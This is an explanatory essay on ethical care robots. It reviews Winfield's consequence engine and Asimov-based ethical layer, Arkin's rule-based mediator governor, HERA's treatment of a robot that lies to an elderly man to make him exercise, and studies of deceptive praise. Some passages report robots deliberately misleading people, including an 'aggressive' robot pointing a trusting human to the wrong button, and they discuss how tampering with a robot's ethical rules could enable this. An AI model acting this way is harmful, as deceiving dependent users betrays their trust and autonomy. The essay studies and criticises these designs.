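| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the move that is least dangerous for the person. In this case, that move is ahead and to the right, so the robot bumps into the person before she reaches the hole.

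*How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025) also describes this as the move with the lowest combined score, which is a different rule. Both rules choose the same move here, because ahead and right totals 8 and the next best moves total 10. But if the collision would damage the robot more, with a score of 7 for example, the total would be 11. A robot that added up the scores would then stand still and let the person fall, while the 2014 rule would still send it into her path.

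### One robot in danger, then two

The team tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots. Robot A had the engine. Robot H stood in for the person and could not sense the hole, a virtual area 60 cm square in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real time and restarted every half second, so each round could simulate 300 seconds, enough to look 10 seconds ahead for each of about 30 actions.

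On its own, A avoided the hole every time. In every run where H headed for the hole, A left its route and came close enough to trigger H's collision avoidance, which turned H away. A then continued to its goal.

The team then added a second endangered robot, H2, at the same distance from the hole. Winfield's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014) reports that in 33 runs, A saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. A had time to reach at least one of them, but it often set off towards one, detected that the other was also in danger, and turned. The engine kept no memory of its last choice, so it could change course every half second. Most of the successes were luck, because small differences in starting positions and times made A detect one danger before the other.

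The team left out a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought ethicists should write it. *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, a set of slides by Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), says that sticking to the first decision would be just as bad. That seems too harsh for this experiment, where sticking to either choice would probably have saved someone. The criticism is fairer for a care home, where a nurse may catch the first resident while the robot is still on its way and a second resident still needs help.

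Going back and forth has the worst result of all, but the engine never scores it because it simulates only one move at a time. The dithering therefore comes from this limit in the simulation, not from consequentialism. A robot that considers Emma's requests for a drink one by one makes the same kind of mistake.

### The ethical layer

Winfield and Dieter Vanderelst turned the engine into an *ethical layer*, a separate part of the control software that checks, ranks or blocks actions on ethical grounds. The layer in *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) has one module that generates possible actions, one that predicts their results and one that evaluates the results. The last module can either approve or reject each action, which leaves a set of permissible actions, or score the actions to rank them. Engineers can test a separate layer without testing the whole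 robot, and they can give it different rules for different users.

Vanderelst and Winfield used Asimov's laws to test it. They didn't think the laws suited real robots, but they wanted a simple code written for robots. In short, the laws are:

1. Do not injure a human, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. Obey humans, unless that conflicts with the first law.
3. Protect yourself, unless that conflicts with the first two.

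The experiments used two Nao robots in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres with two small tables, A and B, one of which counted as dangerous. One Nao played the human and could give spoken orders. The other, the helper, had the ethical layer, which ran about once a second. The helper could walk at 0.08 metres per second, and the human at 0.03. The helper predicted the human's destination from the direction she faced, then considered going to A, B or one of three points on her expected path. Both robots stopped when they came within half a metre of each other, so the helper could stop the human by getting in her way.

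The layer predicts how far from the danger each of them will end up, *d* metres, and converts this into a safety score:

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

This gives about 0.08 at the danger itself, 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.92 at half a metre. The human counts as in danger if her score is 0.75 or less, which means closer than about 36 cm. In the 2016 version, the layer then combines the two scores as follows:

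- If the human is safe and has given no order, the total is the robot's score plus the human's.
- In all other cases, the total is the human's score alone.

If the best and worst totals differ by more than 0.2, the layer makes the robot take the best action. Otherwise the robot carries on with what it was doing. Vanderelst and Winfield ran four experiments five times each.

| Experiment | What the human does | Robot's starting goal | What the robot did |
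|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Stands still | B, which is dangerous | Went to A |
| Obedience | Stands still and orders the robot to B | B, which is dangerous | Went to B |
| Human safety | Walks towards A, which is dangerous | B | Stopped her, then went to B |
| Safety against an order | Walks towards A, which is dangerous, and orders the robot to B | B | Stopped her first, then went to B |

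In the obedience experiment, the layer leaves the robot's own safety out of the totals because of the order. The human is safe either way, so the totals are equal and the layer doesn't intervene. In the last experiment, the human's score would be about 0.08 if the robot went straight to B and close to 1 if it stopped her. The layer therefore delays carrying out the order until she is out of danger.

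In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) score obedience as 1 for following an order, −1 for ignoring it and 0 if there is no order. When the human is safe, the total is the robot's safety score plus 0.75 times the obedience score. If she orders the robot to go to the dangerous table, obeying therefore scores 0.08 + 0.75 = 0.83, and refusing scores at most 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. When the human isn't safe, the total is her safety score alone.

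This formula gives the right answer in all four experiments but doesn't always prioritize the first law. For example, if obeying lets the human end up 25 cm from the danger, for a total of 0.5, and disobeying keeps her well away, for a total of at most 0.25, the robot will obey.

The 2016 version had a different problem. When two humans walked towards two different dangers, the robot went to the slower one, who was further from harm. Vanderelst and Winfield had not foreseen this, and thought it more reasonable to save the person closer to danger first and then try to save the other. The layer selects the single action with the best total, so it never evaluates saving one person and then the other.

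### Ranked rules and a record of decisions

*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, by Bremner, Dennis, Winfield and colleagues, replaces the total with a series of comparisons. The robot first compares two actions by how far from danger they leave the human. It compares how well they carry out her order, and then how safe they are for the robot, only if they are equally acceptable on that first measure, so obedience cannot make up for danger to the human.

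They also added a recorder, which they call an *ethical black box* after the flight recorders in aircraft. It keeps a timestamped record of where everyone was, which actions the robot considered, how each one scored and which rule determined its choice. If Edith fell while the robot stood by, her family could find out whether it had failed to predict the fall or had predicted it and ranked something else higher. A single total score would make that much harder to work out.

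Ranked rules are also easier to verify with *model checking*, in which a program goes through every combination of inputs and looks for a choice that breaks a rule. Checking each law took less than a minute when the robot had two possible actions. With three, Bremner and colleagues gave up after a week and succeeded only after adding assumptions about how the comparisons behave. Each law then took about three days. These checks prove that the robot's choices follow the laws given its predictions, but not that the predictions are right.

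### Is the design consequentialist?

Winfield's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015) reports that the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper read the 2014 paper and concluded that the robot was ethical in a limited sense and that its ethics were consequentialist. She argued that consequences matter to some extent in almost any plausible moral theory. The robot can therefore take account of one kind of moral consideration, which is much less than choosing the right action all things considered.

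The robots in these designs are consequentialist because they never reject an action for what it is. Asimov's laws resemble a list of duties in strict order, but a consequentialist can also rank outcomes strictly, holding that no amount of damage to robots outweighs an injury to a person. Although the first law forbids injuring a human, the 2014 robot will bump into a person to prevent a worse injury. A deontological rule against hitting people would exclude that move, and the person would fall into the hole whichever of the other three moves the robot chose.

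Reilly-Cooper's label fits except for obedience, which is harder to classify. In the 2016 version, obedience works like a duty, because an order counts whether or not any good comes of it. In the 2017 version, obeying is part of a good outcome for the human, on the assumption that she prefers to have her orders followed. The robot walks to the dangerous table in both versions.

Winfield adds that a robot can estimate consequences, and that it is much harder to see how to build one with deontological ethics. This is true of duties that depend on motives, but a prohibition such as "Never put medicine in food" is easier to program than any simulation. Without such a rule, the ethical layer would not stop the robot from hiding Edith's pill in her jam, because its scores cover physical danger and orders but not deception.

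The robot usually helps by blocking people's paths, which is also a problem. This counts as restraint under the Mental Capacity Act, but the layer doesn't check whether the person has capacity. It also gives no weight to where the human wants to go, and Bremner and colleagues' version assumes the human doesn't know which objects are dangerous. If Edith has seen that the floor is wet and wants to cross it anyway, the robot will stop her. If she tells it to get out of the way, the first law takes priority over her order. The Nao experiments didn't test this, because the human only told the robot where to go.

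### Predicting people

The simulated human in these experiments walks in a straight line and stops when the robot comes close. Vanderelst and Winfield say that modelling people may be the hardest part of the layer, but that a model only needs to be as complex as the robot's job requires. For example, RIBA, a nursing robot that lifts people out of bed, uses a model of the human body to estimate how comfortable they are.

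They also suggest using the layer for the Andersons' case of refused medicine. The robot would keep reminding the patient as long as the predicted harm or benefit was above some threshold, and a health worker or a database would supply the figures. This would probably work, but the simulation would contribute very little.

Even in the arena, the predictions were often slightly wrong. For example, H didn't travel in a perfectly straight line. The 2014 robot still worked because it started a new simulation from H's actual position every half second, and the prediction error shrank as the robot got closer. Bremner and colleagues' robot predicted walking times incorrectly and reached the human from the side instead of the front. They added a rule that favours places where the robot would arrive well before the human. The robot then met the human head-on, but closer to the danger.

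A robot can make such corrections only if it can detect the error. Overhead cameras tracked every robot in the arena, and the team told A where the hole was. But no camera can show how much Edith minds being followed around, so if the robot estimated this wrongly, it would repeat the mistake in every new simulation. A 10-second simulation is also too short to show that Marie is losing the strength to walk because the robot fetches all her drinks, though it is long enough to prevent a fall.

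### One changed line

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) adapted the layer to a guessing game. One Nao again played a human, who had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other Nao knew the answer. It could do nothing, go to either button itself, or point to either one, and in its model, the human went wherever it pointed. The safety formula was unchanged except that *d* was now the distance from the wrong button. The team then changed the line of code that combined the robot's score and the human's into a total.

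| Version | Total | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | Pointed to the correct button if she was heading for the wrong one |
| Competitive | The robot's own score | Went to the correct button itself, sometimes blocking her way |
| Aggressive | Minus the human's score | Pointed to the wrong button if she was heading for the correct one |

The paper reports three runs for each situation. A robot programmed to follow the pointing played the human, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real people would be misled. It does show that a robot needs the same knowledge to help someone as to harm her. To help Edith take her pills, for instance, a robot has to know when she gets confused and what will persuade her. The aggressive version did the most damage to someone who trusted it, and a person who depends on a robot every day has little choice but to trust it.

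Vanderelst and Winfield describe three ways this could go wrong outside the laboratory. A manufacturer could build in subtle misconduct to make money from naive or vulnerable users. A user or technician could choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose. Hackers could also change the rules. Vanderelst and Winfield consider this the most serious risk, because an explicit ethical layer puts control of the robot's behaviour into a few lines of code.

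To prevent bad settings, they recommend rules that neither users nor engineers can adjust. This conflicts with Misselhorn's proposal, in which each user sets the weights. A compromise would be to let Edith choose how often the robot reminds her but not whether her welfare counts for or against an action. Someone would still have to decide which settings users can safely change.

They consider protecting against hacking by making the robot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and run without any if that fails. Edith's robot could then stop trying to prevent her falls whenever the connection drops. They also doubt that such measures would stop a determined attacker, and conclude that the risks raise serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all.

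The experiment doesn't quite justify that conclusion. The danger comes from the robot's knowledge of the user as much as from its ethical rules, and a care robot needs much of that knowledge to do its job. Leaving out the ethical layer would remove one target for attackers, but a hacked robot could still mislead Edith about her pills. The argument is stronger for robots that would have no reason to model people closely without an ethical layer.

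In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield writes that two years earlier he had thought the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks, but that he was no longer sure. In his 2025 talk, he said that there were still no ethical robots in real-world use and probably wouldn't be for some years. He considers it more urgent to work on the ethics of the people who design and use robots, since driverless cars and assisted-living robots are developing quickly. In Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148* (March 2026), he discussed new standards for ethics and transparency in robotics.

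## A robot that enforces rules between patient and caregiver

Winfield's robots are built to keep people out of physical danger, but a patient can also suffer from the way her caregiver treats her. Parkinson's disease makes this more likely because it weakens patients' control of their muscles, including those in the face. Many develop *facial masking*, a blank expression that hides what they feel. The disease can also affect posture and tone of voice, so a patient may seem bored by a conversation she is enjoying.

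Even professionals misread masking. Pettinati and Arkin (2015), in *Towards a Robot Computational Model to Preserve Dignity in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, cite research by Linda Tickle-Degnen of Tufts University, who found that caregivers judged patients with more masking to be less sociable, less mentally capable and more depressed. Their later paper, *Identifying Opportunities for Relationship-Focused Robotic Interventions in Strained Hierarchical Relationships* (2019), opens with the example of a patient who is proud of her independence. Her caregiver wonders aloud whether she needs more help and remarks that she seems depressed. The patient says nothing because she doesn't want to argue with someone whose care she needs.

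*Preserving Dignity in Patient Caregiver Relationships Using Moral Emotions and Robots* (Arkin, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen, 2014) introduced a project to put a small robot in the room as a mediator between patient and caregiver. The goal was to give each person a true picture of what the other was feeling, without trying to "fix" the relationship (Arkin, 2014, *Ameliorating Patient-Caregiver Stigma in Early-Stage Parkinson's Disease using Robot co-Mediators*). Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, led the work on the robot's ethical software, which has two parts. An "ethical adaptor" uses the robot's body language to respond to subtle problems, and an "intervening ethical governor" makes the robot speak up in more extreme situations (Shim, *Intervening Ethical Governor*).

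### Rules from a military robot

Arkin first designed an ethical governor for lethal military robots. According to Communications of the ACM, it checked whether a human had created an obligation to engage a target and whether international humanitarian law prohibited doing so. If no prohibition applied, a further stage looked for the weapon and firing position most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. The governor therefore used both deontological rules and a calculation of outcomes. Arkin told Robohub that he had meant the architecture to work in more than one setting.

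Shim and Arkin (2015), in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, kept the military governor's obligations and prohibitions but left out its calculation of harm. The military governor could only give or withhold permission to fire. A mediator has to choose among several things to say and do, so they turned the constraints into if-then rules. The prohibitions in the care version also limit what the patient does, instead of what the robot does.

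| Rule | What triggers it | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|
| No yelling | The patient's voice stays well above its usual volume | Say "Let's calm down now" |
| No foul language | The patient uses too many foul words | The same |
| No interrupting | The patient talks over the caregiver, except for sounds like "uh-huh" | The same |
| No withdrawing | The patient is silent for too long | Ask "Do you feel bad?" or tell a joke |
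| Stay until the end | The patient is out of the seat for too long | Ask the patient to come back |
| Safety first | Something matches a listed risk to the patient or caregiver | Say "I think it's not safe. Let's stop it now" |

Each rule is a short record that includes its type, clinical source, the condition that triggers it and the response. For yelling, the robot measures the patient's average volume during the first few minutes. The patient triggers the rule by then exceeding that average by a set margin for a set time. If the average is 60 decibels, the margin is 15 and the time is three seconds, a patient who spends five seconds at 78 decibels will trigger the rule. For safety, the robot compares what it senses with a list of risks that staff have drawn from the patient's medical history and the doctor's instructions.

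If several rules apply, the robot follows a ranking that an expert has set, with safety first. It speaks one randomly chosen line for the highest-ranked rule and can add gestures from lower-ranked ones. If a violation keeps recurring, the robot stops using the response that failed.

Shim and Arkin took much of their guidance on anger from a manual for outpatient treatment of substance abuse. It advises staff to identify the inappropriate behaviour, state that it is not allowed and explain the consequences. An occupational therapy expert on Parkinson's reviewed the rules and warned that the robot must not blame patients, so Shim and Arkin revised its responses.

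### What nine older people thought

Shim, Arkin and Pettinati programmed the governor into Nao, the humanoid robot that the Andersons had also used, and published an evaluation in 2017. They filmed actors in four scenes: a patient has an angry outburst, withdraws, tries to leave early or breaks a safety requirement. They had planned to show the recordings to Parkinson's patients and caregivers, but instead interviewed nine people aged 60 or over.

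*Assistive robots for the social management of health* (Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, 2020) reports that the participants considered the safety intervention the most appropriate and essential. They reacted badly to the other three, in which they thought the robot sounded judgmental, commanding and critical. They would have preferred it to give the caregiver a subtle sign and let her handle the problem. *Could your next doctor's appointment be mediated by a robot?* (Torres, 2017) adds that they worried about privacy and wanted to know whether both parties would consent to the robot. One participant responded to the idea of a robot saying "please calm down" with "I'd smack him."

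Nine people watching actors can't show how common these reactions are, or how patients would feel with the robot in the room. But the team had already revised the robot's lines to avoid blame, and the participants still heard it, probably because the robot corrected the patient in front of the caregiver, however politely.

A robot's rebuke can help in other circumstances. Pettinati and Arkin describe an experiment by Malte Jung and colleagues in which an actor insulted a participant during a group task. Participants thought better of the actor afterwards if a robot had rebuked him than if it had made a general remark about the task. That robot was defending the person under attack, whereas the governor rebukes the patient, who depends on the caregiver.

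Caregivers may want a sterner robot than patients do. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz cite a study in which relatives caring for people with dementia wanted a neutral third party that would make the person take medicine, exercise or stop eating unhealthy food. The patient would be unlikely to see such a robot as neutral. One caregiver in the same study wanted something gentler, a reminder that her husband's anger came from his dementia and not from poor care on her part. The governor's lines about anger all address the patient, so it has no such reminder for the caregiver.

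### What the rules leave out

The governor is easy to predict and explain. A family could read all six rules before agreeing to use the robot, and a nurse could trace each intervention to a particular rule and its clinical source. The robot chooses at random only which line or gesture to use, and which rule to apply when two have equal priority.

Five of the six rules apply only to the patient. Shim and Arkin want to protect the dignity of both people, but a caregiver who shouts or interrupts doesn't break any rule unless she creates a safety risk. In the 2019 example, the caregiver has just misjudged the proud patient, and the only rule likely to apply is the one against being withdrawn. The robot would then tell the patient that she isn't speaking much today and ask whether she feels bad, which repeats the caregiver's mistake. Parkinson's also makes some people speak slowly and struggle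 to find words, so a long silence may be a symptom of the disease.

Shim and Arkin say they can add more rules, and they chose these six partly because a robot can detect violations. Shouting is much easier to detect than condescension, but condescension may do more damage to a patient's dignity. A robot that enforces only what it can measure will mostly intervene when someone is loud, silent or out of their seat.

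The rules also don't account for why someone is behaving badly. In an example from Torres, a patient gets loudly frustrated because he can't open a pill bottle, and the robot replies, "I understand. Let's calm down a little bit!" The patient would probably prefer help opening the bottle. The robot would also tell Edith to calm down if she shouted at the nurse because she believed her pills were poisoned.

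The governor also does not consider whether intervening will make things worse. Its record of failed responses shows only whether the violation continued. If a patient stops shouting because the robot has humiliated him, the robot will count that as a success, and if he then stays silent long enough, it may ask him why he isn't talking.

This problem is serious for the governor but less so for deontological rules in general. A robot with its own duties could have the rule "Never correct a patient in front of the caregiver" and a second rule requiring it to signal to the caregiver instead. Together they would meet the participants' main objection without the robot having to calculate outcomes. The nine rules in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) do govern the robot's own conduct. For example, if a patient isn't exercising during a training session,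 the robot normally waits until the patient has rested for a minute before showing the next exercise. But the robot's designers leave severe physical problems to other parts of the software, so even these newer rules work only in situations the designers planned for.

### Dignity as something to measure

The same project also had a very different way of protecting dignity. In the model that Pettinati and Arkin proposed for the ethical adaptor in 2015, a patient loses dignity when her shame greatly exceeds the empathy her caregiver shows. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the formula they adapt is

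*shame* = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *τ* − *θ*

Each *c* is the strength of one source of shame, such as ridicule or a feeling of inadequacy, and each *w* is its weight. *τ* is a constant, and *θ* is the patient's own threshold for shame. Suppose ridicule has strength 2 and weight 3, inadequacy has strength 1 and weight 2, *τ* is 0 and *θ* is 3. The patient's shame is then 6 + 2 − 3 = 5. If a similar formula gives the caregiver's empathy as 2, the gap between them is 3. A robot with an upper limit of 2 for this gap would use body language to alert the caregiver.

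Arkin's laboratory had used a version of this formula to model guilt in military robots, in order to restrict their use of weapons. The care robot would estimate shame from the patient's words, gaze, heart rate and any worsening of her tremor. This monitoring is much more intrusive than listening for shouts, which makes the participants' question about consent harder to answer.

The adaptor is closer to consequentialism than the governor is, because it responds to how the patient feels, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. It also satisfices, since any gap within the limits is good enough. Pettinati and Arkin don't want the robot to push for as much empathy as possible, because a caregiver can show too much.

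A paper in the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy* (2018) uses another measure of dignity, the patient's autonomy. The robot tries to give exactly as much help as the person needs, and doesn't require the patient to be polite. With the pill bottle, it might suggest a better grip before offering to open the lid.

### Choosing by the state of the relationship

Pettinati and Arkin (2018), in *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, replaced the list of patient misbehaviour with a model of the relationship. In their model, the caregiver has more power because the patient has to entrust her physical wellbeing to the caregiver. The robot stays in the background unless the patient's dignity is at risk.

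The model draws on transformative mediation, a method that human mediators use. In this view, conflict makes both people feel weak and alienates them from each other. A mediator tries to help them speak clearly and listen to each other, and lets them decide whether to agree.

| Problem | Example | Robot's aim |
|---|---|---|
| Insensitive caregiver | She looks away or raises her voice | Encourage empathy |
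| Very negative patient | She withdraws or glares | Lift her spirits |
| Mixed or missing signals | Someone's face and voice don't match | Encourage that person to reflect |
| Mismatched responses | The caregiver ignores the patient's distress | Bring their responses closer together |

Mixed signals and mismatched responses each count as two states, one for the caregiver and one for the patient, which makes six in total. The robot chooses an intervention as follows:

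1. It converts recent sensor readings into simpler observations, such as "speaking loudly".
2. It uses these to decide which of the six states are present.
3. It picks the behaviour that addresses the most important one.
4. It draws a particular version of that behaviour at random, with some versions more likely than others, and updates the odds.

If three versions have weights of 5, 3 and 2, for instance, the robot uses them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. It updates the weights before it acts, so the update can't reflect the patient's reaction to that intervention. The robot can also do nothing, which matters because, as *What Could a Social Mediator Robot Do?* (2023) points out, designers need to understand when a mediator is necessary.

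The new model again considers outcomes, since it judges an intervention by whether the relationship improves. But it still chooses interventions using rules that link each problem to a behaviour in a fixed order of priority. Unlike Winfield's robots, which simulate their movements, the robot doesn't simulate what would happen if it spoke or stayed quiet. The approach is also partly deontological, because a transformative mediator trusts people to make their own decisions and doesn't steer them towards an agreement, even one that would make both happier.

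### Can the robot recognise a problem?

The 2019 paper tested how well software could detect two of the six states, an insensitive caregiver and a very negative patient. The participants were 31 Georgia Tech students, 28 of whom remained in the analysis. Each spent 15 minutes preparing an argument about whether concealed guns should be allowed on campus, working with an actor posing as another student. The actor always took the opposite side. To create unequal power, the experimenter put one of them in charge of the final argument, which supposedly determined how much both would earn. A robot sat nearby making small movements unrelated to the conversation, and most participants ignored it.

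Pettinati and Arkin compared the software's ratings of the recordings with those of two human raters. When the software flagged negativity in the less powerful person, it was right 42% of the time, and it found 38.5% of the cases. For insensitivity in the more powerful person, it was right 51.6% of the time and found 21.1% of the cases. The raters saw signs of weakness in about 40% of all the less powerful students' segments, so flagging segments at random might have worked almost as well for negativity. The raters agreed with each other only moderately, which suggests that the task is hard for people too.

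Some students spoke loudly and quickly because they were excited, while others dismissed the actor in a flat voice. Parkinson's patients would probably be harder to interpret. The software compares the speed and length of people's utterances with typical values for relaxed conversation, so it could mistake slow or broken speech for distress. The 2018 model also treats a lack of expression as a problem state, although a blank face is the symptom that the project was meant to stop caregivers from misreading.

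Pettinati and Arkin conclude that a robot's early interventions should be positive and make no assumptions about anyone's feelings. The robot should encourage people to talk to each other and wait for several signs of trouble before drawing attention to an emotion. A consequentialist calculation supports this advice. Suppose that telling the caregiver she is upsetting the patient has a value of +3 if true and −4 if false. If the robot is right 42% of the time, the expected value is 0.42 × 3 − 0.58 × 4 = −1.06, so the robot should not tell her. Inviting the patient to say more might have a value of +1 if something is wrong and −0.5 if nothing is. Its expected value is 0.42 × 1 − 0.58 × 0.5 = 0.13, so the robot should try it.

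The robot doesn't make this calculation, and the figures for benefit and harm are invented. To replace them with real ones, somebody would have to measure how people react when the robot intervenes. Pettinati and Arkin were running such a study in 2019, using the same procedure and a robot that intervened when it detected strain. Arkin's list of publications, which runs to April 2026, includes no paper reporting the results.

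## A robot that lies for the patient's good

Pettinati and Arkin hoped that their robot would give patients and caregivers a truer picture of each other. A robot could also mislead a patient because doing so would probably benefit the patient. Nurses and relatives often mislead people with dementia for the same reason. Hiding Edith's pill in her jam would deceive her without words, but a robot that can talk could also lie to her.

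### Mr. Smith and the junkyard

HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", is a software library that lets a robot judge the same situation by several ethical principles. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel's *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* applies it to a robot that looks after an elderly man, Mr. Smith. The robot's job is to get him to exercise and eat healthy food, but he has very little motivation, so the robot tells him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails. This is a lie, but it gets Mr. Smith to exercise every day.

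HERA describes the situation with a *causal agency model*. The model lists the robot's possible actions and their consequences, with equations for what causes what. It also records what the robot intends by each action, and it scores whatever is good or bad. Each action or consequence either happens or doesn't, so the model contains no probabilities. Here the robot can lie or refrain from lying, and lying sets off a chain of consequences:

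1. The lie gives Mr. Smith a false belief, scored at −1.
2. The false belief motivates him.
3. Because he is motivated, he exercises.
4. Because he exercises, he is healthy, scored at +5.

If the robot doesn't lie, Mr. Smith stays unhealthy, which scores −5. The robot intends to tell the lie and intends Mr. Smith to be healthy, but it does not intend the false belief.

HERA then checks both options against a logical formula for each principle.

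| Principle | Lying | Refraining |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Forbidden | Not applicable |
| Pareto | Permitted | Permitted |

The utilitarian principle adds up the scores for each option and permits only the option with the highest total, or several if they tie. Lying scores −1 + 5 = 4 and refraining scores −5, so the robot has to lie.

The *principle of double effect* allows people to cause harm as a side effect of doing good, but not as a means of doing good. For example, a doctor may give a dying patient morphine for pain although it might shorten his life, but may not kill him to end the pain. In HERA, an action has to meet five conditions:

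1. The action itself is good or neutral.
2. The agent doesn't intend anything bad.
3. The agent intends something good.
4. Nothing bad is a means to something good.
5. The good consequences outweigh the bad ones.

The lie meets every condition except the fourth. To check that condition, HERA removes the false belief from the model. Mr. Smith then has no motivation, doesn't exercise and isn't healthy. The false belief is therefore a means to his health, and the principle forbids the lie. A deontologist might object that lying is wrong in itself, whatever Mr. Smith ends up believing. Moving the −1 from the false belief to the act of lying can represent this view, and the lie then fails the first condition instead.

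Lindner and colleagues are less clear about refraining. In their text they call it permissible under the principle of double effect, but in their table they mark the principle as not applicable. The table fits their definition better, because the principle's conditions apply to direct consequences, and refraining has none in the model.

The *Pareto principle* forbids an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Lying makes Mr. Smith healthy but gives him a false belief, and refraining does the reverse. Neither option is at least as good as the other in every respect, so the principle permits both.

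### How bad a false belief has to be

Lindner and colleagues assumed that a false belief scores −1. If it scores *x* instead, lying totals *x* + 5 and refraining still totals −5. Utilitarianism then favors refraining only when *x* is below −10, which means a false belief has to be more than ten times as bad as they assumed. The threshold is this high because the model counts health twice, as a gain if Mr. Smith has it and as a loss if he doesn't. In their example of a runaway trolley, avoiding a death also earns a bonus equal to the harm avoided. If avoiding a false belief earned the same kind of bonus, refraining would total −5 − *x*, and the threshold would be −5.

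The model also leaves out some likely harms. Mr. Smith may worry about the robot, feel guilty on days when he is too ill to exercise, or discover the lie and stop trusting anything the robot tells him. If the false belief counts as −1, the utilitarian robot would tell the truth only if these extra harms added up to more than 9.

The robot would lie even if it expected the lie to fail. Suppose the lie works with probability *p*, and Mr. Smith stays unhealthy if it doesn't. Lying is then worth −1 + 5*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 6, which is better than the −5 for not lying whenever *p* is above 10%. Most people would want much better odds before frightening an old man with a story about a junkyard, which suggests that the penalty for the false belief is too small.

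The other two principles do not depend on the size of the harm. Double effect forbids the lie whether the false belief scores −1 or −1,000, and however much good the exercise does. The Pareto principle permits the lie in all these cases. It would let the robot terrify Mr. Smith, as long as he got some benefit he would otherwise have missed.

HERA's version of double effect is too strict in another way. Suppose Mr. Smith hates exercise, so the model scores it at −1. If the robot gets him to exercise by honestly explaining the benefits, the exercise is still a bad thing used as a means to a good one, his health, so the fourth condition forbids honest persuasion too. Philosophers usually reserve the principle for serious harms, but HERA's formula applies it to anything with a negative score. The same formula permits throwing the heaviest passenger off a sinking boat to save three others, because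 he would drown anyway, so the throw doesn't count as the cause of his death. HERA applies its definitions correctly in both cases, so a designer who dislikes the results has to change the definitions.

### When the robot is unsure

HERA can also represent doubt about what people value. The robot keeps several versions of the model with different scores, assigns each a probability, and updates the probabilities when it sees people praise or punish something. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a robot that doesn't know whether people value cakes or deaths, and they assume that people punish something with probability 0.8 if it is bad and 0.2 if it isn't.

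The same method works for Mr. Smith. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to a false belief scoring −1 and scoring 0. It then sees a nurse scold a colleague for misleading a patient. The probability that false beliefs are bad rises to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. Double effect permits the lie only if false beliefs are harmless, so the robot's confidence that the lie is permissible falls from 50% to 20%. Under the utilitarian principle it stays at 100%, because lying has the higher total whether a false belief scores −1 or 0.

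Lindner and colleagues don't say how confident the robot has to be before it acts. Scolding is also a biased source of evidence, because people can only scold the robot for lies they notice. A robot that learned this way might conclude that people object mainly to its getting caught.

When the principles give different answers, as they do in Mr. Smith's case, HERA lets a robot signal uncertainty and ask a human. The project's robot, Immanuel, can defend several ethical views. In *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot*, Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen had people talk to Immanuel about whether a lie was permissible. Immanuel first said it was unsure, then disagreed with whatever the participant thought and asked for reasons. This may help people examine their own views, but a nurse who needs a decision would get little help from a robot that always disagrees.

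### What students thought of the lie

In *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots*, Wächter and Lindner (2018) had Immanuel, a robot secretly controlled by an experimenter, tell 30 students about Mr. Smith's dilemma and three others. Sixteen students thought the robot in Mr. Smith's story should lie, and 14 thought it shouldn't. They then heard what it had done and rated how much blame it deserved, from 0 to 100. The median was 35 if it had lied and 10 if it hadn't. The difference (p = 0.042) was no longer significant after a correction for testing four dilemmas.

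The most common argument was that the lie was useful (nine mentions). Students also said that Mr. Smith alone was responsible for his health (seven), that the lie would betray his trust (five), and that they wanted the robot to find another way to motivate him (five).

Wächter and Lindner added up the median blame for all four dilemmas. A utilitarian robot would receive 215 points of blame and a deontological one 60, and they concluded that rules or values might suit companion robots better than utilitarian calculation. The lie accounts for only 25 points of that difference. Most of it comes from a babysitting robot that lets a child watch a forbidden film and a shopping robot that receives too much change from a cashier and donates the extra to an orphanage. Wächter and Lindner treat both as the utilitarian choice, but a careful utilitarian would also count the parent's lost trust and the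 cashier's lost money.

### False praise for sorting pills

Many older people sort their medicines into a box with a compartment for each day. Someone with memory problems may need training to do this, and may give up if she keeps getting it wrong. A robot that helps her practise could tell her about each mistake or say that she is doing well.

*Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Chen, Surendran and colleagues, 2022) reports an early 2020 survey about this kind of deception. The researchers compared it with letting a child win at the board game Connect Four by playing badly or letting the child cheat. They regarded pill sorting as high-risk, because a mistake could be fatal, and the game as low-risk.

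Chen and colleagues asked 100 laypeople, recruited online, for their own opinions. They also invited 30 ethics experts, of whom 22 responded. The experts had to say what each of five theories implied, regardless of their own views. Only the experts could answer "uncertain".

Each scenario had two versions. In one, the older adult and the child had each made one mistake. In the other, the older adult had sorted half the pills wrongly and the child had lost five games in a row. Everyone was frustrated. The table gives the p-values for the difference between pill sorting and the game.

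| Basis for the answers | One mistake | Serious mistakes |
|---|---|---|
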